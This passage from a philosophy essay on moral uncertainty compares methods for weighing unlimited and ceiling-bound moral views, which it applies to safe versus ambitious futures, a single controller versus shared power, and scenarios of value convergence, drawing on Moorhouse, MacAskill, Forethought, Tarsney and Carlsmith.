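| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average score for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53.

This average assumes that the step from extinction to the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, but the views themselves don't require that. Multiplying all of a view's scores by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks gambles, so the unlimited view's scores for the four futures could just as well be 10,000, 1, 0 and −10,000. Common-sense utopia would then average about 0.87 and the best feasible future 3,334, so common-sense utopia's share of the best would fall from 0.53 to about 0.00026.

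A future with a score that low needn't be bleak. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse points out that the joy, freedom and discovery in such a world would be real, and could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far.

### Other ways to choose the unit

The evaluator could instead give every view the same range from the worst feasible future to the best, or the same distance from the worst to extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject these methods, along with the simple average, because all of them depend on how big the universe is. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unlimited view, this made the best feasible future vastly better. If that future must still count as 1, a good deed of a given size counts for less than a billionth of what it did before.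 It would be absurd for an unlimited view to lose nearly all its influence because more turned out to be at stake.

Another method equalizes variance. The evaluator starts with a fixed probability distribution over how the future could go. She then divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around their average. This is attractive because no view has higher stakes than any other in general, although one may still have more at stake in a particular choice.

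She could also compare the views in pairs, using what each pair agrees on. The unlimited view and the ceiling-only view treat bad things in exactly the same way, so it is natural to count the worst feasible future as equally bad on both. The two views with a ceiling agree about good futures, so she can count the best feasible future as equally good on both. Together, these matches put all three views on one scale. With the figures in the table, she has to multiply the unlimited view's scores by 10,000, which is where the 0.00026 came from.

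Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends a similar strategy. He looks for classes of moral theories that share principles strong enough to support comparisons, rather than for one method that covers every theory. The strategy suits three kinds of utilitarianism but helps less with moral truth and the sum of everyone's views, which may have no principle in common.

The pairwise method also gives the unlimited view a lot of influence. A footnote in MacAskill's series suggests a way to resist this. Someone who doesn't yet know what the world is like might expect an unlimited view to give the most weight to worlds where people could create far more value than is possible in this one, perhaps infinite value. If the view's influence goes mainly to those worlds, it should have very little in ours.

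### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the methods on a choice between two options:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

A rough calculation can use the scores given earlier, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. Each row below has its own unit, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

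| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Distance from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise matches | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the ceiling-only view determines the ranking, because a 10% chance of a future at −10,000 subtracts 1,000 points, and the stakes on the other views are not comparable. In the last row, the 70% chance of eutopia adds 7,000 points on the unlimited view, which easily outweighs the dystopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill report the same rankings for these two methods. When they equalize variance, the options score nearly the same, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

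That last result depends on the probability distribution. Suppose it gives the best feasible future 10%, common-sense utopia 40%, the worst feasible future 1% and extinction the rest. The upside-focused option then wins by 0.74 to 0.63. If the worst future instead gets 0.1%, and extinction the difference, the safety-focused option wins by 0.66 to 0.08. Lowering the worst future's probability in the distribution gives that future more weight in the choice, because it accounts for nearly all the spread in the ceiling-only view's scores. When the spread shrinks, that future's score of −10,000 amounts to more standard deviations.

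Another problem with equalizing variance, Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is that it can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every moral theory the person finds at all credible. He raises the same objection to other approaches that avoid comparing value between theories, including following the theory the person finds most credible.

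Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the unlimited view should usually dominate choices among futures better than extinction, because they think the more plausible methods assign that view the largest difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future. Once very bad futures are possible, plausible methods can disagree about which option is best.

### The methods applied to a controller

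The same calculation can compare a centralized future with a shared one, though the probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose all three views agree about the best use of resources and differ only in how value adds up. A single controller has a 30% chance of creating the best feasible future and a 1% chance of creating the worst. Otherwise, the controller builds monuments that are worth nothing. In the shared future, a tenth of the resources go to the best use and nothing bad happens. The shared future scores 0.1 on the unlimited view, and we assume it scores 1 on the two views with a ceiling.

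| What the views agree on | Controller | Shared future |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | −33 | 0.70 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Variance (1% chance of the worst future) | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Pairwise matches | 934 | 334 |

Only the pairwise method favours the controller. It gives the unlimited view most of the influence, and on that view a 30% chance of all the attainable value is better than a guaranteed tenth of it, even after subtracting for the risk of the worst future. If he has only a 5% chance of creating the best future, every method ranks the shared future higher. The pairwise method ranks the two equally when his chance is about 12%.

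So an evaluator who accepts the rest of the example and is confident that power selects for bad rulers can reach a verdict without deciding how to weigh the views. But if she thinks a controller might be unusually wise, the method of weighing them matters a great deal.

### Three scenarios for convergence

She may also be unsure how far other people's idealized values would match her own. Forethought distinguishes three scenarios for how far values would converge under good conditions, where converging includes being motivated to act on the shared values. Beings who start with different preferences might converge hardly at all. Humans might generally converge with one another, but not with aliens or AI systems. Or a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems might broadly converge.

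Forethought thinks the middle scenario, though a common view, is less likely than the other two. If mostly-great futures are a narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to it. Something about the world would have to lead people to the same values, such as much better arguments for the correct view, or experiences that feel good in a way that makes people recognize them as good. Whatever did this would probably lead aliens and AI systems to those values too. That inference seems stronger for arguments than for feelings, since an AI system that felt nothing couldn't learn what is good by feeling it.

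If almost nobody converges, someone with linear values seems to have a reason to seek power for herself, since anyone else's rule would be nearly worthless to her. Forethought replies with an example in which seeking power achieves little. A person starts with a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold, which raises the future's value from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if she held all the power.

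Under broad convergence, Forethought supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, the future will achieve 10% of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.10, or a millionth of the maximum value. Raising the share of potential achieved by one in a million adds nearly as much, 0.8 × 0.000001. Forethought thinks that someone who devoted her life to either task could make a larger difference than these, so she would achieve more under broad convergence than the power-seeker achieves without convergence.

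### Whether to act as if values converge

This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. If the evaluator gives 90% to almost no convergence and 10% to broad convergence, and each strategy is useless in the other scenario, then her work for broad convergence must gain more than nine times as much when it succeeds to have the higher expected value. That is possible, but Forethought offers only a judgment about how much one person can do.

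The arithmetic also depends on starting with very little power, a limitation acknowledged in a footnote in MacAskill's series. Someone with 1% of all power who could double it would gain roughly 1% of the maximum by her own values, about 10,000 times as much as the person in the example. The argument may dissuade an ordinary reader from seeking power, but it does little to dissuade the few people who could plausibly become a single controller.

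The two gains are also in different units. One is a fraction of what the evaluator could achieve with all the power, and the other is a fraction of the best future by values that many beings would share. Treating those two maximums as equally valuable is the simple method that Moorhouse and MacAskill reject for moral views. The method is more reasonable if the evaluator's own idealized values would be the same in both scenarios and only other people's would differ.

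Forethought's second reason for acting on the assumption of broad convergence, which it calls much more debatable, is that MacAskill's idealized values would probably depend on whether there is convergence. He expects that he would care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale if there is broad convergence, but that his values would stay closer to common sense if there isn't. He therefore thinks much less is at stake for him without convergence.

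A thought experiment from Carlsmith helps test this. An angel offers you a deal in which you get $100 if there are moral facts that can't be reduced to facts about the natural world. If there are none, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Some philosophers think nearly everything that matters depends on such facts existing. Their view implies that they should accept the deal even if they think such facts very unlikely to exist, but Carlsmith would refuse it.

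Suppose Martha pays if values converge broadly and burns the children if they don't. MacAskill would surely refuse this too, but refusing is compatible with his reason, because someone with common-sense values cares a lot about burning children and perhaps very little about distant galaxies. So his reason can justify giving less weight to the galaxies if values don't converge, but not giving less weight to everything else. It also depends on his own psychology, so an evaluator who expects to have linear values whether or not others converge can't use it.

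### When one decision-maker does better

Broad convergence doesn't by itself favour sharing power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives a reason to want a single decision-maker if the value of the future is the product of several factors. Suppose there are five decisions, and one wrong answer ruins everything. If separate groups make them, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A single decision-maker who has a 50% chance of getting all five right, and otherwise gets all five wrong, is less likely to get any given decision right but far more likely to produce a good future.

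The example exaggerates, since nobody's successes and failures are so closely linked, and separate groups could correct one another's mistakes. Forethought also warns people against concluding that they themselves should be the ones to decide. People usually achieve more by working for things that others also want. Someone behind a veil of ignorance would rather increase the total than enlarge one person's share, and Forethought thinks people should often act as if they were in that position. They should also doubt that they would use great power as nobly as they now intend.

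### Does choosing the weights need another standard?

A deeper objection applies to every method for combining standards. To choose a method, the evaluator needs a standard for judging methods. If she is also unsure which standard to use for that, she needs another method to combine the candidates, and so on without end.

The regress arises in the controller example because the controller also needs a method for combining the methods. Suppose she gives equal credence to the pairwise method and to fixing the range from worst to best. Averaging the scores in the table gives the controller's future about 467 and the shared future about 167, but only because the pairwise method uses bigger numbers. If she instead rescales the scores so that the gap between the two futures is equally large under each method, the two futures tie.

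She might look for a neutral procedure, but moral views disagree even about whether each view should get an equal say. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters most has no obvious reason to give hedonists the same influence. Carlsmith gives an example of a procedure that seems neutral but favors one side. In another of Martha's deals, she pays $100 if nihilism (the view that there are no facts about what people should do) is false, and burns the children if it is true. A judge asks a version of you from each possible world for advice on the deal. The versions from worlds where things matter say that you should take the money. The nihilist can't say that you shouldn't, because in his world nobody should or shouldn't do anything, so the judge accepts. The nihilist may care about the children as much as anyone, but he couldn't express that by answering the judge's question.

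An evaluator who tries to work out how much value the monuments lose under every standard has a similar problem. A realist can try to answer the question directly, but a subjectivist first has to know whose values it is about.

One reply is that the same regress would rule out reasonable beliefs about ordinary matters. People are also unsure how to weigh evidence, and how to weigh the methods for weighing it, but they still form reasonable beliefs about whether it will rain. The evaluator has to use some method, but she doesn't have to justify it at every higher level first. This is a good answer to someone who says she can't choose at all, but it doesn't show that an evaluator who weighs the standards differently is mistaken.

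Carlsmith asks which bets she would actually accept. One button saves a single life if there are irreducible moral facts, as in Martha's first deal, and another saves N lives if there aren't. Suppose she gives 10% to there being such facts, 1% to things mattering without them, and 89% to nihilism. If she counts only lives that matter, and they matter equally with or without such facts, she should be indifferent when N is 10. If she thinks everything matters ten times as much when such facts exist, N should be 100. But if she would press the second button to save just one life, her choices don't match her stated weights. Carlsmith's own point of indifference is an N below 1.

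The bets give her usable weights, but they come from her present attitudes. A subjectivist may accept this, since Forethought argues that even idealizing her values requires similar choices, such as how much to trust intuitions relative to simple principles. A realist will regard the weights as a guess about how much weight each view deserves.
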